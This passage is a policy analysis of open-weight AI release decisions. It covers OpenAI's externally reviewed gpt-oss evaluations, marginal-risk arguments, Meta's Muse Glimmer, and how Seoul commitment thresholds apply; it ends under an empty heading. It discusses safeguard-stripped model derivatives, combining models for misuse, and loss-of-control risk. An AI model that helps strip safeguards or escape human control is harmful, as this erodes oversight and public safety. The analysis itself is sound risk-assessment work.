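OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as highly urgent.

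METR made 17 of the recommendations and later published an account of its review. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned either additional tests or ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR therefore looked at whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous. It did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

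METR also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that, without any malicious intent, heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result for others to build on.

The reviewers' suggestions made the worst-case estimate more demanding. OpenAI added training material on finding errors in laboratory procedures and created TroubleshootingBench, whose questions draw on procedures that are not available online. It updated an old virology test, stated more clearly what resources it assumed an attacker would have, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. It also corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance and reran all the models. Because ProtocolQA is important to the High classification, the error could have changed the conclusion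 if left uncorrected.

OpenAI turned down three of the urgent recommendations. One was to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers practical laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap. It also declined to repeat every test by generating several attempts and picking the best, because it expected little gain.

METR counted five of its six urgent recommendations to OpenAI as fully implemented. It considered the sixth, a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. An outsider can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 but cannot check that either model was below High.

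The same secrecy would make an adjustment under section 4.3 hard to check. OpenAI would have to show that a rival's model is High, but nobody outside the company knows which scores it counts as High. Anyone could run the tests on the rival's open weights, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had applied its own standard.

METR's independence was also limited because it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI reviewed and approved its account before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but that METR removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the published version, which OpenAI considered confidential. A reviewer should treat METR's account as good evidence about the method but not about whether the release was wise.

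### How far open models trail, and when a clause could apply

The open models that OpenAI compared in 2025 are now well behind the best ones, so a developer would need to choose new comparators. It would also need to estimate how long it is likely to wait for an equivalent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. The British AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months, but only for cybersecurity. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reported a longer gap of 6 to 12 months.

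The table applies each estimate to a leading closed model released on 1 September 2026.

| Estimate | What it covers | When an open model might match it |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 4 months | Overall capability | January 2027 |
| AI Security Institute, 4 to 7 months | Cybersecurity | January to April 2027 |
| *Open Technical Problems*, 6 to 12 months | Overall capability | March to September 2027 |

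On that date, OpenAI announced that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If the Institute's estimate held at that level of capability, an open model with similar hacking skills could appear by April 2027. OpenAI could then ask whether section 4.3 allowed weaker safeguards. If a company's framework bars an open release only until someone else has published an equivalent model, a four-month lag means the ban lasts only about four months.

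Biology may already have reached this point. OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology in July 2025, and on any of these estimates open models would have matched its overall capability by July 2026. That is a reason to test the leading open models in biology, but it doesn't establish equivalence, because estimates of overall capability or hacking don't measure how well an open model troubleshoots a virology experiment.

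These averages also don't show that the lag ends when a particular developer decides to publish. The first company to release an open model at a new level of danger has no open equivalent to cite, so it must either be confident that the absolute risk is acceptable or have made no commitment that prevents the release. Until a company takes that step, the others cannot use the clause.

One company's decision can also close most of a gap between hosted and open-weight models at once. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis scored Meta's best hosted model, Muse Spark 1.2, at 57 on its general index, 22 points above Muse Glimmer. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg on 10 August calling Muse Spark 1.2 Meta's latest foundation model and promising to release its weights soon. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Meta did so on 15 October,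 a little over nine weeks later. By then, TechCentral.ie reports, Meta had launched a more advanced model that it was keeping closed.

A short lag leaves little time to prove equivalence properly. OpenAI's reviewers had to limit themselves to changes OpenAI could make in 14 business days, and the list of rival models still grew before the work was finished. By the time a company finishes a careful comparison, the model it compared against may well no longer be the strongest one available. This doesn't weaken the company's claim of equivalence, since a stronger open model would only support it. But the company should not use old results to argue that a rival's safeguards are weak, because a later version may have stronger ones.

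### What Meta published about Muse Glimmer

When Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, it published less evidence than OpenAI had for gpt-oss, but it explicitly compared the model with other open models. Meta argued that its safety framework did not formally apply, because Muse Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark and so does not count as frontier AI. It assessed the model anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower in all three risk areas.

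Meta measured only chemical and biological risk directly. The table gives the scores it published, with the larger Kimi K3 included for context.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Work with human pathogens | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
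| Hazardous biology knowledge | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Meta concluded from these scores that Muse Glimmer was roughly in line with other models of its size and strictly less capable than larger open-weight models, and was therefore "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". The scores support the comparison with models of its size fairly well. Muse Glimmer led its class on two tests and trailed Gemma on the other four. The table's only evidence for the claim about larger models is Kimi K3, which scored higher on every test, but by only 1.7 points on ProtocolQA and 2.6 on hazardous biology knowledge.

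This is an availability argument, since a threat is only "new" if existing models don't already enable it. Meta's other test fits the "substantially contribute" standard in its 2026 framework better. Meta tested Muse Glimmer on the same set of real attackers' bottlenecks it had used for Muse Spark, and again rated the risk moderate or lower. If the two tests had given different results, the framework would have given Meta no reason to prefer the comparison with Kimi K3.

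Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control from the identical ratings of Muse Spark 1.0, reasoning that Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker. This inference holds only if Muse Spark 1.0 received its ratings without help from safeguards that exist only on Meta's servers. A reviewer should check this in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, whose overall finding of acceptable risk concerns the model's deployment inside the Meta AI assistant.

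The largest gap is in worst-case testing. Meta has committed to train models further on dangerous subjects before publishing their weights, but its model card for Muse Glimmer does not mention this training. Meta may have decided that the commitment did not apply, since it considers the model outside the framework. However, The Indian Express reports Meta as saying that it had evaluated Muse Glimmer against the framework's standards for open-weight models. The model card does not identify any scores as coming from worst-case tests, so a reviewer should ask for the results if Meta ran them. Without those results, Meta has shown that Muse Glimmer as released resembles the other small models, but not that it would still resemble them after an attacker had retrained all the models.

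Other companies are more likely to cite Muse Spark Open, the version of Muse Spark 1.2 that Meta published in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as a model for coding and agentic work. Access is easy to prove because anyone can download the weights and, according to CNA, run the model on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Its rank as the most capable American open model overall doesn't establish how capable it is in biology or cyberattacks. To cite it, a company would have to retrain both Muse Spark Open and its own model, test each for the relevant danger, and report where its own was more capable.

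## Testing the claim that one more open model adds no risk

If a company has shown that a rival's open-weight model matches its own in a dangerous domain, it can argue that publishing its own model adds no risk. A determined attacker can already download, alter and run the rival's model, and will always be able to. Withholding the new model would therefore prevent very little harm, while researchers, small companies and security teams would lose a model they could inspect and adapt.

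The claim that one more open model adds no risk is a substitution argument, which assumes that an attacker who can't get the new model will use a rival's instead and do just as well. That assumption is more plausible for some attackers than for others, and it is irrelevant to harms that need no attacker, such as accidents.

### Where the marginal-risk argument comes from

The standard account of marginal risk for open models comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their version covers only deliberate misuse, and its baseline is closed models or older technology such as web search. They propose six steps for assessing it:

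1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that would exist without open models.
3. Describe the defences that would exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same tools on their own systems. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models made them much easier for unskilled people to make, and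 users could easily get around the models' guardrails.

The second case weakens the substitution argument. Photoshop was already widely available and could produce similar images, yet open models added risk because they were easier to use. Likewise, a new open model that more people can run could add risk even if an equally capable one is already available.

Steps 2 and 3 also describe a world without open models, whereas a developer relying on an availability clause includes the rival's open model in the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines, so the developer isn't misapplying their method. They also caution that their framework can't settle a release decision by itself, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and doesn't cover unforeseen dangers.

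Since 2024, the idea of marginal risk has spread faster than the evidence about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents marginal risk as one way to assess open models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also recommends assessing it, but notes that most evaluations still don't do so systematically. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss against rival open models are a rare example of a detailed comparison.

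The low rating for software flaws may also be out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. OpenAI's Astra model has since reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and open models trail the frontier by only months, so a developer citing the 2024 rating should check whether those assumptions still hold.

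### Whether attackers know about the rival's model

Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to match an equally capable rival's. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely.

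An attacker may not know which model would help him most, because companies don't always publish what they learn about dangerous capabilities. He may use the one he has heard of. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack, and each would have a 1 per cent chance of success with a suitable model. Forty of them know about the rival's model and can use it. A better-known company then publishes an equivalent model, which raises the number of people with a suitable model to 70.

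| Situation | Attackers with a suitable model | Chance of success for each | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rival's model is public | 40 | 1% | 0.40 |
| A better-known equivalent is also public | 70 | 1% | 0.70 |
| The second model is no better known, but the two work better together | 40 | 1.5% | 0.60 |
| The second model is better known, and the two work better together | 70 | 1.5% | 1.05 |

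In the second row, the expected number of successes rises by 75 per cent although the two models are equally capable. If 95 of the 100 attackers could already use the rival's model and the new release raised that to 98, expected successes would go from 0.95 to 0.98, and the company's claim would be nearly right. The result depends on how many attackers can already use the rival's model, which a capability test can't measure.

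A famous release could also draw attackers away from a more dangerous model. Suppose the new model has better safeguards and gives each attacker only a 0.5 per cent chance of success. If 20 of the original 40 attackers switch to it and 30 newcomers join them, expected successes are 20 × 1% + 50 × 0.5% = 0.45, still above the original 0.40. If all 40 switch, the total falls to 70 × 0.5% = 0.35. A company could therefore reduce risk by publishing a well-protected model, but only if enough attackers switch to it from the less protected one, and determined attackers are the least likely to switch.

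Download figures suggest that fame matters. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By 23 May 2026, people and automated systems had downloaded gpt-oss-120b 37.8 million times. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a model in the same size class released about three months earlier, had 4.4 million downloads. The most downloaded model over 250 billion parameters was DeepSeek's original R1, with 24.8 million, compared with 8.8 million for its improved version, R1-0528, released a few months later. If people chose the most capable model, the order would probably be reversed.

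These figures are only a rough guide to how many people use a model. Automated software tests download the same files repeatedly, while a cloud company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Gpt-oss-120b also has about half as many parameters as the Qwen model and is cheaper to run, so its lead may be due as much to its lower hardware requirements as to OpenAI's reputation. The data also don't show which downloads came from people with harmful intentions.

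### Whether switching is easy

People who use open models through a hosting service seem to switch easily. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it accounted for 27.2 per cent of the text that leading open models processed on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models. Meta's share on the same service fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to nothing by August in Lambert and Brand's data, which cover only the ten most-used open models each month. These users could change models without buying equipment or installing anything. Most were ordinary customers, and a hosting service can see what they do.

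Someone who wants to avoid that oversight must run the model themselves, and the largest open models need expensive computers and considerable skill. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore expects the misuse risk from these models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

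A smaller model that matches a larger one on a dangerous task can therefore add risk, because it gives the same help to people who couldn't run the larger model. Meta left this out when it defended the release of Muse Glimmer partly by pointing to larger open models, including Kimi K3, that scored higher. A person without the hardware for Kimi K3 might still be able to run Muse Glimmer. A reviewer should compare what each model costs to run as well as what it can do.

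Whether another open model adds risk also depends on its users' skill. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes ordinary users, who don't modify models, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, who can. One skilled group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users then only have to download. Two models may therefore be equivalent for a professional team even if ordinary users can get only one of them in a form they can misuse.

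### Modified copies and how people use them

Modified versions of open models, or derivatives, are now very common. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that a search of Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026 found 3,471 models from which someone had deliberately removed the safeguards. Others had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found 11,598 models without safeguards, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. That count includes compressed copies and some models that never had safeguards, so the lower 2026 figure doesn't show a decline.

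These numbers partly support the substitution argument, because one more model adds little to the thousands of unprotected models already in circulation. But 10a Labs also studied software built on these models and found that use depends more on convenience than on supply. It identified 1,643 applications on GitHub, and the number created each month rose from about 30 in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, when simpler ways to install the models became established. The supply of new unprotected models didn't surge until that November, when it went from about 89 a month to about 338. One family of models powers 30 per cent of the applications, mainly because it is very easy to install.

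10a Labs classified a quarter of the applications (411) as explicitly malicious. It called the rest ambiguous, since a chatbot without refusals can serve many purposes. An AI model did the first sorting of the Hugging Face files. Neither count measures harm, because a malicious application may have no users and serious criminals are unlikely to publish their work on GitHub.

Repackaged models now account for a large share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face up to August 2025. Among models created in the final year, one community account that publishes compressed versions of other developers' models received 16.4 per cent of downloads, more than DeepSeek's 9.6 per cent. Whether a new model reaches people with ordinary computers can therefore depend on whether volunteers adapt it, and they tend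 to choose popular models. Lambert and Brand found that by February 2026, 69 per cent of new derivatives were based on Alibaba's Qwen family.

A company that wants to claim its open model would only substitute for a rival's should check which versions of the rival's model are available, as well as the official files. If easy-to-run versions are already widespread, the new release probably gives unskilled attackers little extra help. If the rival's model exists only in its original form and the new one is likely to attract volunteers who make it easier to run, the release could help those attackers a lot.

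### Whether two models are worse than one

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that people can misuse several models together to do things that none of the models would do alone. Comparing two open models only with each other can therefore miss risks that arise when they are used together.

The condition that a new open model adds no risk is easiest to meet when the model is nearly identical to an existing one, because it then adds little. It is harder to meet when the models' strengths differ, as they did among the open models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss. A company that treats several public models together as the "equivalent" of its new model should also test whether someone who already has those models does better with the new one added.

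### The same argument shrinks the benefits

If the rival's model is equivalent, researchers and security teams can download it just as attackers can, so the new model would give either group little they don't already have. A company that claims large benefits and no added risk must explain why its release would reach many more beneficial users but hardly any more dangerous ones.

One possible explanation is that determined attackers search for the best tool, while most legitimate users take whatever is familiar, trusted or properly licensed. Some organisations may refuse a Chinese model but accept an American one of the same quality. There is some evidence that attackers search, as Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about unprotected models on three underground forums, where experienced users were advising newcomers. However, the growth of applications that 10a Labs recorded suggests that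 convenience also matters to people who want unprotected models. The explanation is therefore more convincing for professional criminals than for opportunists.

Defenders benefit most clearly in cybersecurity. Hospitals, software maintainers and small companies can run an open model on their own systems, adapt it to their own code and keep working if a hosted provider cuts them off. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cautions that this lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than open models improve and reach attackers. Patches take time to write and install, so a company could help by giving security teams access before it publishes the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* regards the wide spread of open models as inevitable and calls for more awareness and resilience. That is a reason to strengthen defences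 whatever any one company does, but it doesn't show that another release is harmless.

### Accidents and loss of control

Accidents don't depend on whether an attacker could have used another model. Williams and colleagues list bad health advice, help with a suicide attempt, and harm to users' mental health, all of which become more common as more people use a risky model.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one million people use a rival's open model and one in 100,000 of them, or ten people, suffers serious harm in a year. A new model with the same flaw attracts 200,000 of those users and 500,000 people who had used neither. The people who switch don't change the total, but the newcomers add five cases, raising it to 15. The claim of no added risk would be true only if every user of the new model came from a similarly risky one. Lambert and Brand found that cumulative downloads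 of the open models they tracked rose sixfold in the year to March 2026, which suggests that new releases bring in many new users as well as drawing them from existing models.

Open weights make accidents harder to correct, because each person running the model has to install the fixed version. Users can also damage the safeguards without meaning to. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often failed to detect it. But a second, independently trained model can limit one kind of accident, in which a single flaw makes thousands of applications that rely on the same open model fail together.

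A second model can nearly double the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that people can no longer stop or correct. If each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing such an event, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might share code or reinforce one another's harmful behaviour, which would raise the risk further.

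The figure depends on the two risks being independent. If both models failed in exactly the same circumstances, the combined risk would stay at 1 per cent. Models that learned from similar data, or from each other's answers, may well share some flaws. A company that wants to claim on this basis that its model adds no risk would have to show that the model shares the rival's flaws and has none of its own.

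The risk also depends on how many copies are running. Suppose each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of control. Ten thousand copies would then carry a risk of about 1 per cent, and twenty thousand about 2 per cent. Copies of the same model share its flaws, but people give them different tools, permissions and instructions, so each new setting is another chance for a flaw to cause harm. The developer can't switch off copies that other people are running.

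The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* takes a different view. It deliberately omits loss of control from its list of open-weight risks because it finds no substantial evidence that open release makes this danger worse than proprietary release does, though it would add the risk if such evidence appeared. This comparison of release methods doesn't show that a second model adds no risk, since a hosted model could also contribute its own 1 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues also set aside AI takeover scenarios, so a company can't use their framework to dismiss this danger.

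### Which harms the claim fits best and worst

The claim that one more open model adds no risk is most convincing when attackers are skilled and the first model has been public for some time, and least convincing when the harm can occur without an attacker.

| Harm | How well the claim holds | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by states and other well-resourced groups | Best | They can find, retrain and run the rival's model themselves |
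| Fraud | Fairly well | Unprotected models are already common, and the measured help is small |
| Weapons or cyberattacks by people with little technical skill | Uncertain | They depend on cheap, easy-to-run versions, which may exist for only one model |
| Sexual images made without consent | Poorly if the new model is easier to use | Convenience brings in people who would not otherwise have made them |
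| Accidents | Poorly | Each new user is another person at risk |
| Loss of control | Worst | Each separately trained model can bring its own chance of failure |

The fraud rating rests on *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), which tested models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Researchers working with law enforcement experts found that current models gave criminals little practical information unless the criminals made extensive efforts to get around the safeguards. The two open-weight models without guardrails gave the most useful answers. Removing safeguards therefore helps fraudsters, but open-weight models without them are already easy to find. The study measured only the information that models provided, so it doesn't rule out that models help fraudsters by writing thousands of convincing messages.

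There is much less evidence about weapons. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. Without such cases, nobody can compare how often attackers succeed before and after a second release. A company that claims its model adds no risk of a biological attack is relying on assumptions about what attackers know, what equipment they have and which models they would combine. It should publish those assumptions with its test scores.

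## Applying the clauses to thresholds meant to be absolute

A company that has shown its open model adds very little risk must still keep its promise not to deploy a model whose risk is intolerable. Whether it can do both depends on which risk it compares with its threshold. In paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, the signatories refer to severe risks "posed by a model or system". When a rival's model is already public, those words have three possible readings:

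1. Absolute risk, the total in the world after the release, whatever its source.
2. Stand-alone risk, which the model would pose if it were the only source.
3. Marginal risk, which the release adds to what rivals' models already create.

### One invented case under the three readings

Suppose a company sets its intolerable-risk threshold at a 0.5 per cent annual chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people. A rival's open-weight model already creates a 1.0 per cent chance. The company's own model would create a 0.9 per cent chance if no other model existed, but releasing it would raise the total only to 1.1 per cent, because most of the attackers it would help can already use the rival's model.

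The company compares 1.1 per cent with its threshold on the absolute reading, 0.9 per cent on the stand-alone reading and 0.1 percentage points on the marginal reading. It may publish only on the marginal reading. The table shows how these results change with the facts.

| Invented situation | Absolute risk | Stand-alone risk | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 1.1%, no release | 0.9%, no release | 0.1 points, release |
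| Nobody else has published a model | 0.9%, no release | 0.9%, no release | 0.9 points, no release |
| The two models help different attackers | About 1.9%, no release | 0.9%, no release | About 0.9 points, no release |
| The company's model is much weaker than the rival's | 1.02%, no release | 0.2%, release | 0.02 points, release |

On the marginal reading, the first company to publish breaks its promise and the second keeps it, even if their models are nearly the same. Once both models are public, withdrawing the company's model would lower the total by 0.1 points, and withdrawing the rival's by 0.2. Both companies could then truthfully report a marginal risk well below 0.5 points, even though their models together create more than twice the risk the threshold allows.

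The absolute reading is too strict to guide one company's releases. The rival has already pushed the total above 0.5 per cent, so the company could not publish any model, including the much weaker one in the last row. It could not even publish a model that helped defenders enough to cut the total from 1.0 to 0.8 per cent. The absolute figure still matters most to the public and to governments, which can act on all the developers at once.

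The stand-alone reading avoids both problems, because a rival's release doesn't affect whether the company meets the threshold. But it doesn't limit the total risk from all companies. If ten companies each published a model with a stand-alone risk of 0.4 per cent, and the risks were independent, all ten would pass and the total risk would be about 3.9 per cent.

Williams and colleagues give an example in which both the stand-alone and the marginal readings fail. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without that owner's mine, so the mine contributed nothing at the margin. If exposure at one mine would not have been enough, each mine's stand-alone contribution was also nothing. Together, the five mines made the illness certain, and some courts would hold every owner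 liable. Dangerous models could combine similarly if attackers needed two of them to complete an attack.

Stand-alone risk is also a marginal risk, measured against a world without other companies' AI models, so the dispute is about which baseline to use. The fixed-date tests that some developers already run come close to measuring stand-alone risk.

### Which reading fits the commitments

A company can make a reasonable case for the marginal reading because the Seoul text lets it define thresholds by context. In paragraph I, the signatories also agree that risk assessments should consider the context in which they develop and deploy a model, which arguably includes whether anyone can already download an equivalent. Nothing in the text stops a company from announcing in advance that it considers an increase of 0.5 points over existing risk intolerable.

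The purpose of a threshold also supports this reading. In the invented case, withholding the model would reduce the public's risk only from 1.1 to 1.0 per cent, and would deprive researchers and businesses of any benefits it might have brought them. A company could reasonably question whether so small a reduction justifies that loss.

The ordinary meaning of "intolerable" counts against the marginal reading. People call a risk intolerable because of how bad it is, and it doesn't become tolerable when someone else creates a similar one. A defender of the marginal reading could fairly reply that an increase in risk can also be intolerable, but the signatories wrote about the risks a model poses, and they agreed to consider the "foreseeable use and misuse" of their own models. An attacker who uses a company's model is misusing that model, even if he could have used another.

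The word "residual" in paragraph IV supports the same reading, because residual risk is the risk left after mitigations, and a rival's release isn't a mitigation. If the company counted it as one, a rival's careless release would lower the company's calculated residual risk without making anyone safer.

Paragraph IV also refers to "pre-defined thresholds", and the signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached one. In the invented case, a reviewer needs an estimate for only one model to check the stand-alone reading, but to check the marginal reading they also need to know how many of the same attackers the two models would help. If the overlap were smaller, so that the release added 0.6 points, the company would be over its threshold with the same test scores. Both estimates are hard to make, which is why real frameworks use capabilities as a stand-in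 for risk. A reviewer can repeat a capability test on a single model, but nobody can yet measure the overlap between attackers well.

Much depends on whether the signatories promised an outcome or a way of behaving. A company that promised an outcome has little reason to hold back if it can't change that outcome, but a promise to behave in a certain way applies whatever the rival does. In the last sentence of paragraph IV, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy", which is a promise about their own conduct.

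The case for the marginal reading also depends on whether the rival signed. If it did, with the same 0.5 per cent threshold, its release broke its own promise. On the marginal reading, that one breach would free the other nineteen signatories to publish equivalents, so the promise would offer little protection. The marginal reading is more reasonable if the rival never signed, because the signatories could not have prevented its release by keeping their promises.

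The stand-alone reading fits paragraphs II and IV best. A company could still adopt the marginal reading without breaking the commitments if it wrote that reading into its threshold in advance, named the baseline and explained the choice. It would have a much weaker case if it switched readings after a rival's release.

### Comparative thresholds never register a breach

Amazon and Microsoft can take existing tools or models into account when they decide whether a model crosses a threshold. This lets them avoid an open conflict with paragraph IV, because a model that adds little to what is available never reaches the threshold, so the promise not to deploy never applies.

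Suppose the company in the invented case had defined its threshold as an increase of 0.5 points over the risk from public models, and the rival published its model in March. In February the company's model would have added 0.9 points, so paragraph IV would have barred its release. In April the same model with the same safeguards would add 0.1 points, and the company could publish it.

The company can say that it defined the formula in advance and applied it consistently. But the amount of danger the formula allows now depends on the market, which makes three of the other Seoul promises hard to keep. The promise to explain changes publicly has little effect, because the limit can rise without the company editing the framework.

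Signatories also agreed, in the text reproduced by AGORA, to define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. If a threshold is comparative, a government that commented on it in February may not know that by April the threshold allows a model it would have barred earlier. The signatories also promised specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. A company might give the example of a model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon. If its threshold is comparative, an accurate example would have to add "unless a public model already does so". If those words are missing, a reviewer should ask why.

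A reviewer can test any comparative threshold by asking what the company would refuse to publish even if a rival had already published the same thing. Meta's 2026 framework partly answers this by requiring effective safeguards for any model that could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, whatever else is available. A company that can't answer has a limit on how far it will go beyond its rivals but no absolute threshold.

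### Adjustment clauses acknowledge the breach

A company that uses an adjustment clause has already found that its model crossed a danger threshold. That is more candid, but it makes the conflict with paragraph IV harder to avoid, because the company may deploy only if it judges the residual risk to be below the threshold.

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how this could happen. OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Suppose OpenAI's usual safeguards would reduce the invented model's stand-alone risk from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent, which is below the threshold. With weaker safeguards, the model's risk would be 0.7 per cent, and the total risk in the world would rise from 1.0 to 1.05 per cent.

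OpenAI could judge that the overall increase is not meaningful, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and show that its model is safer than the rival's, with a risk of 0.7 per cent against 1.0 per cent. It would then have met every condition in section 4.3, but the model's stand-alone risk would still be above the 0.5 per cent threshold.

OpenAI has two ways to reconcile such a decision with paragraph IV. One is to argue that its tolerance for risk was always about the overall increase. This has some support, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it judges safeguards. But OpenAI also requires an internal Safeguards Report that assesses the residual risk of severe harm "based on the deployment", which sounds like the risk from OpenAI's own model. The fixed 2021 baseline for biology also counts against this argument.

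Alternatively, OpenAI could openly change the threshold and give its reasons, as the Seoul commitments allow. In its announcement of the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its "requirements" after confirming that the risk landscape had changed. The public acknowledgement that OpenAI promises in section 4.3 would partly satisfy paragraph IV, but OpenAI would also have to state the new level of risk it accepts and show that the model stays below it. If it announced only that it had relaxed a safeguard, readers would not know whether the old threshold still applied.

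Google's adjustment clause raises a separate difficulty. The 2025 version let Google weigh the benefits of open release, but paragraph IV contains no exception for benefits. A company can consider benefits when it sets a threshold, but it promises to compare only the residual risk with that threshold afterward. If Google relied on benefits to publish a model above its threshold, it would be changing the threshold for that model, and it should explain the decision as a change of threshold.

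### Anthropic's promise to acknowledge the overall risk

The adjustment clause that Anthropic used until February 2026 combined two of the readings. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards on the ground that its marginal risk was small, but required it to acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation that would reduce that risk "to acceptable levels" (quoted by Williams and colleagues).

A company that asks a government to bring a risk down to an acceptable level concedes that the present level is unacceptable. In the hypothetical case, Anthropic would have had to tell the public that the overall risk was 1.1 per cent, that this was too high, and that its own model contributed a small part of it. A company with a comparative threshold would report only that its model was below that threshold.

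Such an acknowledgement would not satisfy the stand-alone reading of paragraph IV or reduce the risk. With open weights, the release would also be irreversible, so the regulation the company asked for could not reach copies people had already downloaded. But the acknowledgement would give governments and the public the absolute figure, which the marginal calculation leaves out. A developer that relies on any availability clause could make the same promise.

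### OpenAI's Critical threshold

The thresholds discussed so far leave room for judgement about what counts as intolerable. OpenAI's Critical level, the highest in its framework, is a better test of whether a company treats any threshold as absolute. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk". Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may release a model at any level if it judges the safeguards sufficient. For Critical models, it must also halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

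Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments is also conditional. Signatories promise to stop only if they can't keep the risk below the threshold, so a company's conditional rule is consistent with the commitments. How much the rule restrains the company depends on who decides whether the condition has been met, and on what evidence.

The rule had its first real test in August 2026 with Astra, the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

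| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI found or decided | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | It would revise its framework and demand stronger evidence of safe behaviour during training | Some Astra training and testing continued, many other tasks stayed paused, and the largest planned training run was on hold |
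| 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place for the largest run | OpenAI restarted that run but held back some smaller experiments |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient for release | OpenAI prepared to launch the model |
| 3 September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra | – |

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning and two days after announcing that the model was Critical.

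### Whether OpenAI halted development

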